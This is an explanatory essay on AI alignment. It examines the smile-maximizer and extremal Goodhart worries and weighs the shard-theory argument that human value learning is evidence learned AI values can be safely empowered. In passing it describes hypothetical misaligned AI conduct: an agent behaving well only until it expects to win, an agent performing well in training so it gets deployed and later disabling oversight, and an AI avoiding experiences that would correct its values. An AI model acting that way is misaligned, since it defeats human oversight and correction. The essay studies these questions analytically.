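# Human Values as Evidence That Learned Values Can Be Safely Empowered

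## Extreme outcomes, learned values and the terms of the debate

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial agents that do what people actually want. One of its oldest worries is that an agent with a slightly wrong goal may behave well only while it is weak. When the agent has few options, the wrong goal and the right one lead to much the same actions, so it may behave well for years. When it has many more options, the two goals can lead to different actions, perhaps with disastrous results.

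Some researchers answer this worry by arguing that humans learned much of what they care about through a process that resembles AI training, yet don't usually sacrifice everything else to one of their values. The best-known version of this argument comes from shard theory, which holds that a mind's values are many separate influences on its decisions, each formed by past rewards and active in certain contexts. Judging the argument requires a clear understanding of the worry and some care with the words "reward", "value" and "power", which are often used in different senses in this debate.

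### An agent told to make people smile

The standard illustration began as a serious proposal by the computer scientist Hibbard (2001). In *Super-intelligent Machines*, he suggested that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire what those machines learned into far more intelligent ones as innate emotions. Human happiness would reinforce these machines' behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard saw some of the danger, and warned that a machine whose only value was average human happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

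Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the danger went much deeper. His essay *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) imagines an agent whose goal is to bring about as many smiles as possible. At first it can do little, so it does what a kind person would do, such as telling jokes. Its makers see people smile and conclude that the method works. Once the agent gains some skill in medicine, it can produce smiles more reliably by paralysing everyone's facial muscles in a permanent beam, an example that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 and that Danaher's commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, retells. With molecular nanotechnology, the agent finds a still better way to meet its goal and covers the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Its behaviour changes at each stage because it has more options, although its goal stays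 the same.

The smiles are tiny because the goal doesn't specify their size. With a fixed stock of matter, an agent that halves the dimensions of a solid figure can make eight times as many, so it can make the most smiles by using the smallest size that still qualifies as a smile. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the general point that an optimizer whose objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem will often set the others, including ones that people care about, to extreme values.

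*Edge instantiation*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, names the tendency of a strong optimizer to satisfy a stated goal through an extreme case its author did not intend. This is worse than ambiguity because optimization makes the unintended result systematic. An agent asked to produce smiles might occasionally surprise its makers if it picked at random among all the things that count as smiles, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring option will systematically choose an extreme case.

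In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objected that the story requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. This has some force against the molecular faces in particular, since a better-trained recogniser would exclude them. But the worry is about what the agent prefers rather than what it can perceive. Yudkowsky, borrowing from David Hume, argues that a preference carries information that even a perfect picture of the world does not contain. An agent could know exactly how the two kinds of face differ, and know which kind Hibbard meant, and still score both as smiles. A richer specification does not obviously help either. In an exchange preserved in Hibbard (2003), *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, the two men argued over a goal that included voices and body language, and Yudkowsky answered that a euphoria drug would satisfy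 it, as would quintillions of miniature mannequins.

Telling the agent to stop at "enough" runs into a similar difficulty, because capping the score doesn't limit the agent's effort. Arbital's example is an agent that must fill a cauldron, with a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Water beyond four buckets doesn't raise the score, but the agent can still raise the probability of scoring 1 from 99.9 per cent to 99.99 per cent by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

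The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a clever agent does not drift towards what its makers meant. The other is that human values are complicated. If somebody could write them down in full, the most extreme solution would be the best one.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Edge instantiation describes where a strong optimizer ends up, and extremal Goodhart gives a reason to expect that outcome to be bad. Extremal Goodhart is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the extremal case, a proxy (the thing an agent measures and pursues) correlates with the real goal in ordinary cases, but the correlation breaks down when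 the proxy takes an extreme value.

Garrabrant's example is height and basketball. Taller people tend to play better, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. Under extremal Goodhart, then, the tallest candidate can be a terrible choice. Regressional Goodhart is a milder effect that comes from ordinary noise. A randomly chosen seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player, who may be a good deal shorter. Under noise alone, the tallest candidate is still the best choice if height is all one knows, though probably an overrated one. This is related to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of top-scoring options to owe their place partly to error.

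*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces the breakdown to two sources. One is fitting too simple a rule to the observed cases, such as a straight line where the true curve bends further out. The other is that the rule may be right for the observed region but the world may work differently elsewhere. For example, the relation between wind speed and height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. More care with the data would help with the first problem but not much with the second.

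In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth illustrates the worry with a numerical toy case. Suppose only happiness *x* and beauty *y* matter, and the true value of a world is *x* + *y*. Neither quantity can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* from exceeding 20, so each further unit of either takes twice the resources of the last. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimizer pursues *x* alone. It starts with three units of each and gives up beauty only when the resource limit forces it to.

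| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy is an excellent guide over the first step. Happiness rises, and the total rises with it to almost 6.64, the highest attainable. Once the budget binds, the optimizer gives up 0.7 units of beauty to gain the last 0.05 units of happiness, because beauty is not in its goal. Anyone who had watched only the first step would have concluded that the goal was sound. Garrabrant describes a similar case, in which a correlation guides the search until the search reaches the boundary of what is possible, and the boundary then determines what gets chosen.

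The result depends on the starting point, however. An optimizer that begins with two units of each, a total of 4, also finishes at 4.25, which is a slight improvement. Neth shows that harm is guaranteed if the starting world contains some neglected feature and every attainable world with the least possible amount of that feature is worse than the starting one. This condition seems plausible for things like freedom or health, but it is a substantive claim about what matters, which the mathematics does not establish.

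Other formal work also finds a danger that is real but conditional. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether optimizing a measure further is merely useless or actively harmful depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. Harm is more likely when the distribution of gaps has a long tail. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found in experiments with simulated agents that optimizing an imperfect proxy past a critical point often, though not always, lowered performance on the true objective across a wide range of environments. The paper also derives a rule for stopping early enough to avoid the loss.

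The philosopher Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, considers extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for value fragility, the claim that if a future is shaped by the intense pursuit of values slightly different from one's own, it will be worth little by one's own values. He does not think the argument is airtight, because it needs a fuller account of when and why the correlation between the two sets of values breaks.

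### Reward, values and behaviour

The smile-counting agent has a stated goal. Modern AI systems mostly acquire their goals, if they have any, in training, which includes reinforcement learning. An agent acts, a signal called the reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely in similar situations. A standard textbook describes this as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Alex Turner, one of the developers of shard theory, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it is a mistake to read this as a description of what the agent wants.

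His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that came before it: that the shop is nearby, that the evening will be fun, that a slice within reach is worth picking up. None of these thoughts is about reward. The person becomes more inclined to seek out pizza and friends, but does not necessarily care about the reward itself.

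Turner's other example, a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin, shows the difference between reward, learned values and behaviour. The *reward* is the signal the trainer sends by pressing a button. A *learned value* is a lasting influence on the robot's decisions that it acquired through learning and that nobody programmed directly, perhaps a pull towards getting rubbish off the floor. The *behaviour* is what an observer sees the robot do, in this case putting rubbish in the bin.

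Behaviour in training is a poor guide to an AI's values, because quite different values can produce the same behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe several such values. The agent might want the reward itself, or something close to it. It might have an unrelated long-term goal, and perform well so that its trainers keep and deploy it. Or it might have a mix of narrower drives that together happen to score well. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that these agents may act very differently once training ends, when one that wants long-term power may try to disable human oversight.

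Researchers disagree about how often trained agents will come to want reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis, since reward is a simple goal and an agent that wants it needs no roundabout reasoning to perform well. Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he leaves open what happens when a language model already trained on a large amount of text undergoes reinforcement learning. His narrower point, that an agent shaped by reward need not want reward, seems secure on logic alone. So training does not automatically lead an agent toward the extreme case of the reward function, though the values it did learn could have extreme cases of their own.

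### Ability and the absence of checks

Empowerment is a large increase in what an agent can bring about, including any increase that comes from losing outside checks. Greater ability and fewer checks often arrive together, but they are different changes. Better instruments make a surgeon more capable without weakening oversight by the courts and the licensing board. An heir who takes an absolute throne has almost no one left who can refuse their orders, even though their abilities have not changed.

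Greater ability and the loss of checks also cause harm in different ways. Greater ability gives the AI more options, such as making molecular smiley faces. The loss of checks leaves nobody to notice the first paralysed face and switch the machine off. Yudkowsky considered both in his 2003 exchange with Hibbard. He argued that the smile goal would appear to work for as long as the AI lacked the physical ability to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it could not win the fight. In the second case, the AI can already try and holds back only because it expects to lose.

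His *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016) considers an agent that suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. If the result would be terrible, only ignorance and weakness had been keeping the agent safe. No human has ever had such knowledge or power. Hibbard noted in 2001 that the highest recorded IQ was about twice the average, while the largest computer of the day may have had at least ten thousand times the power of an ordinary one. History therefore provides much more evidence about people who escaped checks on their power than about people whose own minds grew a thousandfold. Hibbard expected such mental growth to go badly, writing that people are selfish and that giving them superintelligence would be dangerous.

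### From stated goals to learned values

People who worry about extreme outcomes have always applied the worry to learned goals as well as written ones. Yudkowsky (2015) describes an agent that learns its goal from examples of happy, smiling people. Arbital's *Context disaster* includes a case in which a learning algorithm adjusts an agent's goals until its behaviour looks right given the options it has early on. When the agent gains more options, the one it ranks highest is no longer a good one.

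Counting smiles gives an agent a quantity to maximize. A learned value may not work that way, which is a reason to hesitate before extending the worry about extreme outcomes to learned values. Turner's essay mentions people who have learned to care about dogs. Such a person feeds the dog and worries when it limps, but shows no interest in arranging matter to contain as many dogs as possible. Perhaps this is because the caring never took the form of a score, or perhaps the person has never had the power to rearrange matter on that scale.

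Carlsmith points out that the argument from extremal Goodhart, as people usually state it, sets no minimum on how large a difference in values must be to cause disaster, and human beings' values differ. Some of his friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss that Yudkowsky regards as worthless. Either most people, given enough power, would rule disastrously by other people's standards, or something blocks the argument for humans and might block it for an artificial mind too. This raises the questions of whether the worry about stated goals also applies to values that an agent has learned, and whether human beings are a counterexample.

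## The argument from human beings, premise by premise

In July 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student who developed shard theory with him, offered human beings as evidence in an essay called *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*. The essay is mostly about how to choose research problems, and its claim is narrower than the argument that has since developed from it. That argument needs several more premises to conclude that learned values can be safely empowered. Pope has defended versions of most of these premises elsewhere, though not always versions as strong as the argument requires.

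### Diamonds and protein computers

Alignment researchers had long discussed the simplified problem of how to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond has a precise physical definition, so the problem sets aside the complexity of human values, but it is still hard. The AI has access only to its sensor readings, and fooling the sensors may be easier than making diamond. Its model of physics may also change as it learns, so that a goal defined in the old terms no longer refers to anything.

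Turner complained that nobody had shown that this problem has a neat solution, or that solving it would help with the real one. Some people do care about diamonds themselves, and they still care after learning that a diamond is a lattice of carbon atoms. Something in their development caused this, so a causal explanation must exist, whether or not anyone has found it.

The essay's main thought experiment describes human beings as protein computers built by aliens. A visiting alien says that its people dealt with alignment a while ago by training these computers, perhaps with something like reinforcement learning, using crude reward signals such as a circuit that fires when it detects a certain carbohydrate. Some of the computers even ended up with the listener's own values. The alien has forgotten the details and cannot promise that the method works above human intelligence or on other architectures,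 but it leaves behind a few billion trained computers for anyone to study. Turner and Pope think that many researchers who heard this would make it their top priority to find out how the aliens did it.

Turner has insisted that the argument describes real events and is not an analogy. The human genome specifies a brain, the brain learns most of its values over a lifetime, and human brains reliably come to care about things in the world, such as dogs. So some process between the genome and the adult reliably produces values about real objects.

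Turner's argument is about whether we can choose what an AI's learned values are about. He wanted to understand how values are learned well enough to build an AI that produces diamonds, presses green buttons forever, or has humane purposes. The diamond example shows that learned values can be about the intended thing. It doesn't show that they are safe, because an AI that truly cared about diamonds could still be extremely dangerous.

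Turner also explicitly declines to extrapolate from humans as a black box, that is, to observe how people behave and predict that AIs will behave the same way. When a critic of the essay objected that people treat one another well partly because they have similar amounts of power, Turner replied that the critic was reasoning by analogy without addressing mechanisms. The same reply applies to an optimist who expects AIs to be fairly decent because most people are.

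### Five premises

The wider argument, which people often attribute to shard theory as a whole, can be set out like this:

1. People learn their values during their lives, through reinforcement by crude innate rewards.
2. Those values generalize sensibly to new situations.
3. They do not push any single thing to an extreme.
4. All of this would still hold if the person gained vastly more power.
5. AI training resembles human learning in the respects that matter.

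Turner and Pope clearly assert premise 1, although the alien's vagueness about the training method leaves room for doubt. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was then working, illustrates the premise with friendship. A friend's smile is the reward, and it strengthens the inclination to visit or to tell a joke.

On premise 2, Turner has claimed only that what people end up caring about is strikingly regular. He has disclaimed the view that, say, 95 per cent of people form values that one would want in a powerful AI. Pope goes further and argues that a person who grew up showing affection for dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, or one in which dogs suffer. A later essay by Pope and Nora Belrose, *AI is easy to control*, makes a similar claim about people in general. As quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on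 “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), it describes most people as reasonably pro-social but adds that many are selfish "when they can get away with it", which poses a difficulty for premise 4.

Pope defends premise 3 by replying to the story of the molecular smiley faces. He says that a person with a slightly stronger innate reward for playing with dogs would like dogs a bit more, not want to fill the universe with molecular dog faces.

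Pope has also defended a version of premise 4. He thinks dogs would be very unlikely to disappear, however capable the dog-lover became. He is less confident about which person to empower, and expects that many people would harm themselves through reckless self-modification. But the survival of one value falls short of safety. The dog-lover's continued affection for dogs would protect dogs, but not the creatures or people the dog-lover never cared about. To be safe in the sense the argument needs, an empowered person would have to care about everyone the new power could harm, or at least be willing to leave them alone.

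Premise 5 is also Pope's, and he defends it at length. Others have mostly contributed the generalization that connects the premises, that humans as a group are an example of successful alignment. One reader of the 2022 essay, for instance, observed that many theories of intelligent agents do not allow for creatures as well aligned with each other as humans are, and that people deceive one another far less than they could.

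The five premises can support three quite different conclusions.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Humans are worth studying | Some process in the brain produces lasting values, and part of what researchers learn about it carries over to AI |
| Safe learned values are possible | Premises 1 to 4 hold for at least one person, and some feasible way of training an AI is similar enough to how that person learned |
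| Safe learned values are the likely result | Premises 1 to 4 hold for people in general, and premise 5 holds for the AIs that developers will actually build |

### Whether humans are worth studying

The essay itself argues for this conclusion, which is easily the most secure. It doesn't depend on any claim about extremes or power. It would hold even if premise 1 were partly wrong, since discovering that people inherit much of their kindness would still teach a researcher something important about where kindness comes from.

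Pope gave two reasons for the research in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety. The modest one is that anyone who wants an AI to respect human values should have some idea of what those values are and how they arise. The more ambitious one is that the best way to align an AI may be to have it form values through the same underlying process that humans do. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the visible surface more exactly than a human copyist could, but the copyist's version might also match the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint, which the photographer never thought to record. Human values probably have features nobody has thought to specify, and Pope thinks repeating the process that produced them gives the best chance of capturing those features.

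*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, lists predictions that researchers could test immediately in agents trained by reinforcement learning. It also says that the theory gets some known facts about human psychology wrong, and that these failures might well refute it.

Some critics reply that many people had already thought about how humans come to care for each other, and had concluded that the mechanisms would not carry over to a much more powerful mind. That may be a good reason to expect little from the research, but it isn't a reason to think the mechanisms are already understood. Byrnes, who studies how to align an AI that works like the human brain, shows that this first conclusion requires little optimism. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he starts from human social instincts in designing an AI's motivations, even though he expects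 that the scenario he is planning for would probably end in human extinction.

### Whether safe learned values are possible

The claim that learned values *can* be safe needs only an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by producing an example. A single person whose learned values stayed safe under enormous power would be enough, even if most people are untrustworthy and many rulers have been tyrants.

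However, the example must have every property in the claim. The claim here is that some agent with learned values would be safe with *P*, the amount of power a superintelligent AI might have. Many people with learned values have been safe with the power of a neighbour or a schoolteacher, and some with the power of a head of government, but nobody has had *P*. These people therefore prove only that learned values can be safe at human levels of power, which hardly anyone doubts. Premise 4 extends that conclusion to *P*, which is an inference from these cases and not something they demonstrate. The alien in Turner and Pope's story likewise declines to promise that its method scales.

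Pope answers that examples can reveal principles that apply well beyond them. No bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamic principles behind bird flight also made possible machines that lift far more. He argues that until someone understands exactly why some people come to care about others, nobody can say that the process could not work in a superintelligence. That is right, but without that understanding nobody can say that it would work, either. Birds showed that small animals could fly, but it took a theory of lift, and then actual aircraft, to show that heavy machines could too. Alignment has examples of people who care about others, but no comparable theory of how they come to do so.

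He also argues that human variation leaves room for improvement. Picking the kindest person out of a thousand is mild selection, equivalent to about ten yes-or-no choices (2^10 is 1,024). If so little selection is enough to find someone noticeably kinder than average, the process that makes people kind has probably not reached its limit. But whoever does the picking can only see how people behave with ordinary amounts of power. The person who seems kindest may rank first partly because they are good at seeming kind, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse.

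Byrnes avoids needing the missing example by making the claim conditional. If human beings can act in ways that eventually lead to a good future, then AIs that are sufficiently like humans probably can too. If human beings can't, then humanity is in deep trouble whatever anyone builds. This seems sound for a whole society of human-like AIs. It is weaker for one AI acting alone, since the humans who might bring about a good future would presumably do so together, over generations, with plenty of opportunity to stop one another. The argument also depends on making AIs sufficiently like humans, and Byrnes counts the code that would give an AI good social motivations as an unsolved problem.

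### Whether safe learned values are likely

A claim about what is likely depends on proportions, so tyrants now count as evidence against it. Pope accepts this. He said on AXRP that shard theory can't rule out evil, because some humans are evil and a theory that excluded them would be wrong about humans. He thinks the theory shows only that prediction-based learning combined with reinforcement learning can produce real values, so AI developers who use those methods are not doomed from the start. He bases the rest of his optimism on other evidence, including how stable human value formation seems to be and how neural networks behave in experiments.

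In one of those experiments, researchers trained an agent to run through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the upper right. Turner's group later examined the network and found two influences on its decisions, one pulling it towards the corner and another pulling it towards nearby cheese. Pope finds this encouraging, because the agent went on doing roughly what it had done in training, and developers can learn to work with a process that consistent. But the agent had learned a value that its trainers never intended, and they found out only by changing the maze. If an AI could act on such a value at large scale, its developers might not get another chance to get its values right.

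Pope's other source of confidence is the number of human beings. There are billions of people, he points out, each with a slightly different brain, set of innate rewards and upbringing, and each is a data point about how rewards relate to learned values. (He contrasts this with the evolution of the human species, which happened once.) He grants that all of these people come from a small region of the space of possible learning processes. That concession matters a great deal. For *n* observations, any two of which have a correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent observations is

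*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With eight billion people, the effective sample size is about 10 if the correlation is 0.1, and about 100 if it is 0.01. These correlations are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well the safety of one person's values predicts the safety of another's, but they show how much a shared cause can reduce the effective size of a large sample.

How much evidence billions of humans provide therefore depends on the question. They are excellent evidence about how upbringing affects the values of creatures with human rewards. They are closer to a single case for predicting what an entirely different set of rewards would produce. No human has had power *P*, so the sample contains no cases for predicting what happens at that level.

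An AI's rewards will differ from a human's, so premise 5 is crucial. Pope bases his case for similarity on the learning methods. He describes the brain as learning mainly by predicting its next sensory inputs, with rewards then steering what it has learned. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and reinforcement learning then steers them. He regards this convergence as evidence that the two kinds of learning have much in common.

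Similar learning methods can still lead to very different values. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* points out that the learning parts of the brain have largely the same structure in humans and squirrels, but humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their innate reward signals draw them to different things. Byrnes makes the same point with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training turned that simple rule into complicated judgements about which positions are good. Reversing the signs would have produced equally complicated judgements that favoured losing.

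Byrnes also doubts that current training methods supply anything like human rewards. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and those ratings reflect adult preferences rather than a baby's innate drives. He suggests that the innate drive behind laughter, for example, probably involves hormone levels and signals deep in the brain, and looks nothing like an adult's sense of humour. He is willing to consider that ratings might capture adult preferences quite well. But he says anyone who believes that should argue for it directly, and that their argument would then no longer depend on the human example.

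He also lists several differences in the learning itself. A language model trained only to predict text imitates people automatically, whereas a child imitates people because it wants to. Brains also keep expectations separate from desires and continue to change as they think, while the language models of 2023 did not alter their weights while answering a question. Even an AI with human social drives would lack a human body and would not grow up at human speed, so Byrnes warns against assuming that the same drives would lead to the same behaviour.

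Pope replies that value formation can't be very delicate. People born blind lack whatever innate rewards depend on sight, and their brains use the visual cortex for other things, yet they grow up with recognisably human values. This is good evidence that value formation can still work when some of its parts are missing. But blind children still have the rewards that Byrnes considers essential, such as feeling good when a friend is happy or approving. People who lack those social rewards would be a more direct test. Psychopaths may be such people, and if so, their values suggest that value formation depends heavily on a few particular rewards.

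## Whether human values are learned by reinforcement

In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), the essay that CHAI summarised, Turner and Pope argue for premise 1, that people learn their values through reinforcement by crude innate rewards. They try to trace a single value from a baby's first reflexes to an older child's plans. Most of the disagreement is about what this account leaves out.

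### Three assumptions about the brain

Turner and Pope start from three assumptions. First, the cortex, the large outer part of the brain that handles most perception and thought, starts out largely random and acquires nearly all its detailed content from experience. Second, it learns mainly by self-supervised prediction, which doesn't need a teacher to label anything. Third, genes build a fixed reward system deeper in the brain that reacts to simple things such as sugar on the tongue.

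The first assumption rests partly on Turner and Pope's argument that genes can't directly hard-code many human values and biases. A newborn has no concept of death. Children form one later, and the neurons that encode it are probably in a slightly different place in each brain, so genes have no fixed location to connect a fear of death to. Genes can connect reward to the taste of sugar, however, because taste nerves enter the brain at a predictable point.

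Pope also argues that the human genome is too small to list the brain's connections. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. But a short program can produce a very long output, so this limit doesn't stop genes from building elaborate structure out of repeated rules. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that the same reasoning would make it impossible for genes to build a heart or a spine. That objection seems unfair to the argument about death, which concerns the link between an inborn circuit and a concept that does not exist yet, a problem that doesn't arise for hearts. Still, the argument about death rules out only a direct link, and evolution may have found an indirect one.

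### From a reflex to a plan

The worked example is a baby who comes to value juice. At first the baby has little more than reflexes. Its hand happens to close on a juice pouch, the pouch reaches its mouth, and the sugar triggers its reward system. The brain then strengthens whatever was active just beforehand, which machine-learning researchers call credit assignment. Here that was something like an impulse to grab when a pouch is in view, so the baby grabs more readily the next time it sees one.

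That impulse doesn't help when the pouch is out of sight. But the baby sometimes turns its head or crawls, and when juice follows, those movements become more likely too. Meanwhile, by learning to predict its surroundings, the baby develops a model of the world in which objects still exist when nobody is looking at them. The belief that there is juice behind the sofa can then trigger impulses that used to depend on a visual pattern. Later, the baby learns to plan by imagining several actions and predicting the result of each. Whenever a plan leads to juice, the brain strengthens the thoughts that favoured it.

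Turner and Pope call this collection of influences a juice shard. They say it bids for plans that lead to juice, where a bid is a metaphor for how strongly the influences push a decision. One critic complained that their account skips the hardest part, how a bundle of reflexes becomes something that can plan. That is a fair complaint about the mechanism, but the argument about what the baby ends up wanting doesn't depend on those details.

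As in Turner's pizza example, the thoughts the brain strengthened were not about reward, a concept the baby didn't have. The mature juice shard therefore responds to predicted juice. If the child later learns that an electrode could produce the same reward signal without juice, the juice shard will not motivate the child to use it.

*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes a rat experiment that supports part of this account. The experimenters repeatedly showed rats a visual cue just before giving them sugar water. They then gave the rats sugar water along with a chemical that made them ill, which normally puts rats off a food. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no food, and the rats pressed it repeatedly. Since the sugar had lost its appeal, the rats had come to value the cue for its own sake rather than as a means of getting sugar.

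An alignment researcher could read this result in two ways. Reinforcement can evidently create ends distinct from the original reward, but these rats had come to value a light that was of no use to them, simply because it used to appear before something good. Similarly, the agent in the maze learned to head for the corner where the cheese had always been.

### Why most people refuse to wirehead

Wireheading means triggering one's own reward signal directly. Many people know that an electrode in the right part of the brain might produce intense pleasure, yet hardly anyone wants one. This is puzzling if people are basically seeking reward. Shard theory's explanation is that by the time people hear about the electrode, they already care about their friends, their work and food, and a life attached to a machine would serve none of those values.

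The explanation applies only to someone who hears about the electrode before trying it. *Shard Theory*, a 2024 review of whether the theory is true for humans, recounts how a psychologist named Milner accidentally put an electrode in the wrong part of a rat's brain. Rats with electrodes in that region pressed a lever to stimulate themselves until they were exhausted, ignoring food and water even when starving. Shard theory can explain this, because each press strengthened the impulse to press again. Human addiction looks similar. The review points out that a third glass of juice may taste disgusting, whereas most drugs bypass the mechanism that makes people feel they have had enough.

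People sometimes avoid experiences that they expect would change what they want. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes mentions that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. An AI that understood its own training might likewise avoid experiences that would change its values. This would be good if its values were good, but an AI with bad values would be avoiding the experiences that might correct them.

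Miller doubted that people show much restraint about wireheading. He pointed out that they spend hours a day on social media, television dramas and video games, and that some become addicted to fentanyl while others don't. He was using a much broader definition of wireheading, and somebody engrossed in a drama may well care more about the characters than about any reward signal. Even so, the addicts are a difficulty for anyone relying on this part of the theory. It explains why people don't automatically want reward, but it doesn't guarantee that their other values will survive a strong enough source of it.

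Turner and Pope explain kindness in much the same way as the taste for juice. Most people would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, but do far less for a distant child whom a donation could save. Suppose that genes supply a crude circuit that rewards the sight of a smile. Nearly all the times a person was rewarded for helping a child will have been face to face, so the resulting influences on their decisions will be most active when they can see a child. This makes kindness sincere but weaker toward people who are out of sight, which is worrying in an agent whose decisions affect people it never meets.

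### The evidence from twins

Miller's main objection was that shard theory treats the newborn mind as too nearly a blank slate. His evidence came from studies of heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that genetic differences account for. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. If *r*₁ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and *r*₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins, a simple estimate is

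heritability = 2(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

and the corresponding estimate for the effect of growing up in the same family is 2*r*₂ − *r*₁. Suppose the political views of identical twins correlate at 0.45 and those of fraternal twins at 0.25. Heritability is then 0.40, and the family effect is only 0.05.

Those two correlations are invented, but real studies give similar results. Miller reported a heritability of about 40 per cent for political values and about the same for the main personality traits. A 2015 meta-analysis he cited covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. It found an average heritability of 49 per cent, and shared family environment usually had a negligible effect. Religiosity, empathy and attitudes towards dishonesty are partly heritable.

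Miller also stressed that heritability often rises with age. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. He argued that heritability should fall with age if genes set up a reward system before birth and everything else came from experience.

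Pope replied that he would have guessed around 50 per cent. Shard theory does not require everyone to have the same reward system, and he took the successful breeding of tame foxes as a sign that innate rewards vary between individuals. The reward system also keeps working after birth. A newly created artificial agent acts at random, and its behaviour reflects its reward function more and more as training goes on. If genes influence values mainly through rewards, one would expect heritability to rise.

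Byrnes makes the same case in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, arguing that reinforcement learning during life naturally leads to heritable personalities. He explains that parents have a weak effect because they have very little control over what a child finds rewarding. A child who enjoys thinking defiant thoughts is rewarded by each one, perhaps thousands of times a day. A parent can't see those thoughts and can offer praise only a few times a day, which the child may dislike anyway. As adults, people try out different jobs, friends and cities, and tend to settle into whatever suits their innate rewards.

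These replies seem to succeed. Genes can also influence values indirectly. For example, someone born small and weak may learn to be cautious because aggressive people are more dangerous to them. So premise 1 is compatible with the twin studies, at least as far as learning is concerned. But if adults differ in their values largely because their innate rewards differ, then the details of those rewards matter a great deal, as the comparison with squirrels suggested, and it is somewhat harder to call the rewards "crude".

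Twin studies also can't detect the effects that a culture has on everyone in it, because they measure differences among people who mostly grew up in the same culture. Byrnes gives the example of American attitudes to gay marriage, which changed far too quickly for genes to be the explanation.

### Values from other people

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, argues in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) that values are mainly concepts people learn from their culture through language, and are only loosely connected to innate drives. Hunger and thirst produce very strong rewards, but a comfortable person in a rich country can satisfy them easily. The remaining rewards are too sparse to determine how to spend a free afternoon, let alone a life. People therefore take up goals they already have ideas about, and those ideas come mostly from what others have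 said and written.

Millidge calls this speculative and expects to be wrong in many details. A reader who broadly approved of the project objected that evolution must have given people other strong drives, such as a drive for status, that persist after they have eaten. Status is a particularly difficult case for this account because the desire for it might be what makes people absorb their society's values.

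Experimental evidence suggests that children pick up goals from one another. Rigoli and Lennon describe a study in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer. At first the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched others receive discs, but could not see what those others were doing. When they could next earn discs, they did better. Rigoli and Lennon infer that the children took the disc to be something their peers wanted and began to want it themselves. They treat this as a separate process from reinforcement, because nobody had paired the disc with anything the children already liked.

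The larger example is the medieval French serf, who learned to value obedience partly from the lord's punishments and partly from watching other people obey. Obedience could become an end in itself for the serf, as the cue did for the rats, and it also benefited the lord. A value can therefore be sincere and lasting even when its content came from whoever had power over the learner.

The 2024 review agrees that shard theory leaves out a good deal. *Shard Theory* finds that the theory fits what psychologists know about conditioning, which is the learning of associations with reward and punishment, but neglects imitation and deliberate thought. Somebody might reach for a juice box out of habit and then stop on remembering that it belongs to a colleague. The review suggests that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them. (It doesn't exaggerate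 the power of deliberate thought, and remarks that if conscious plans always won, nobody would need to diet.)

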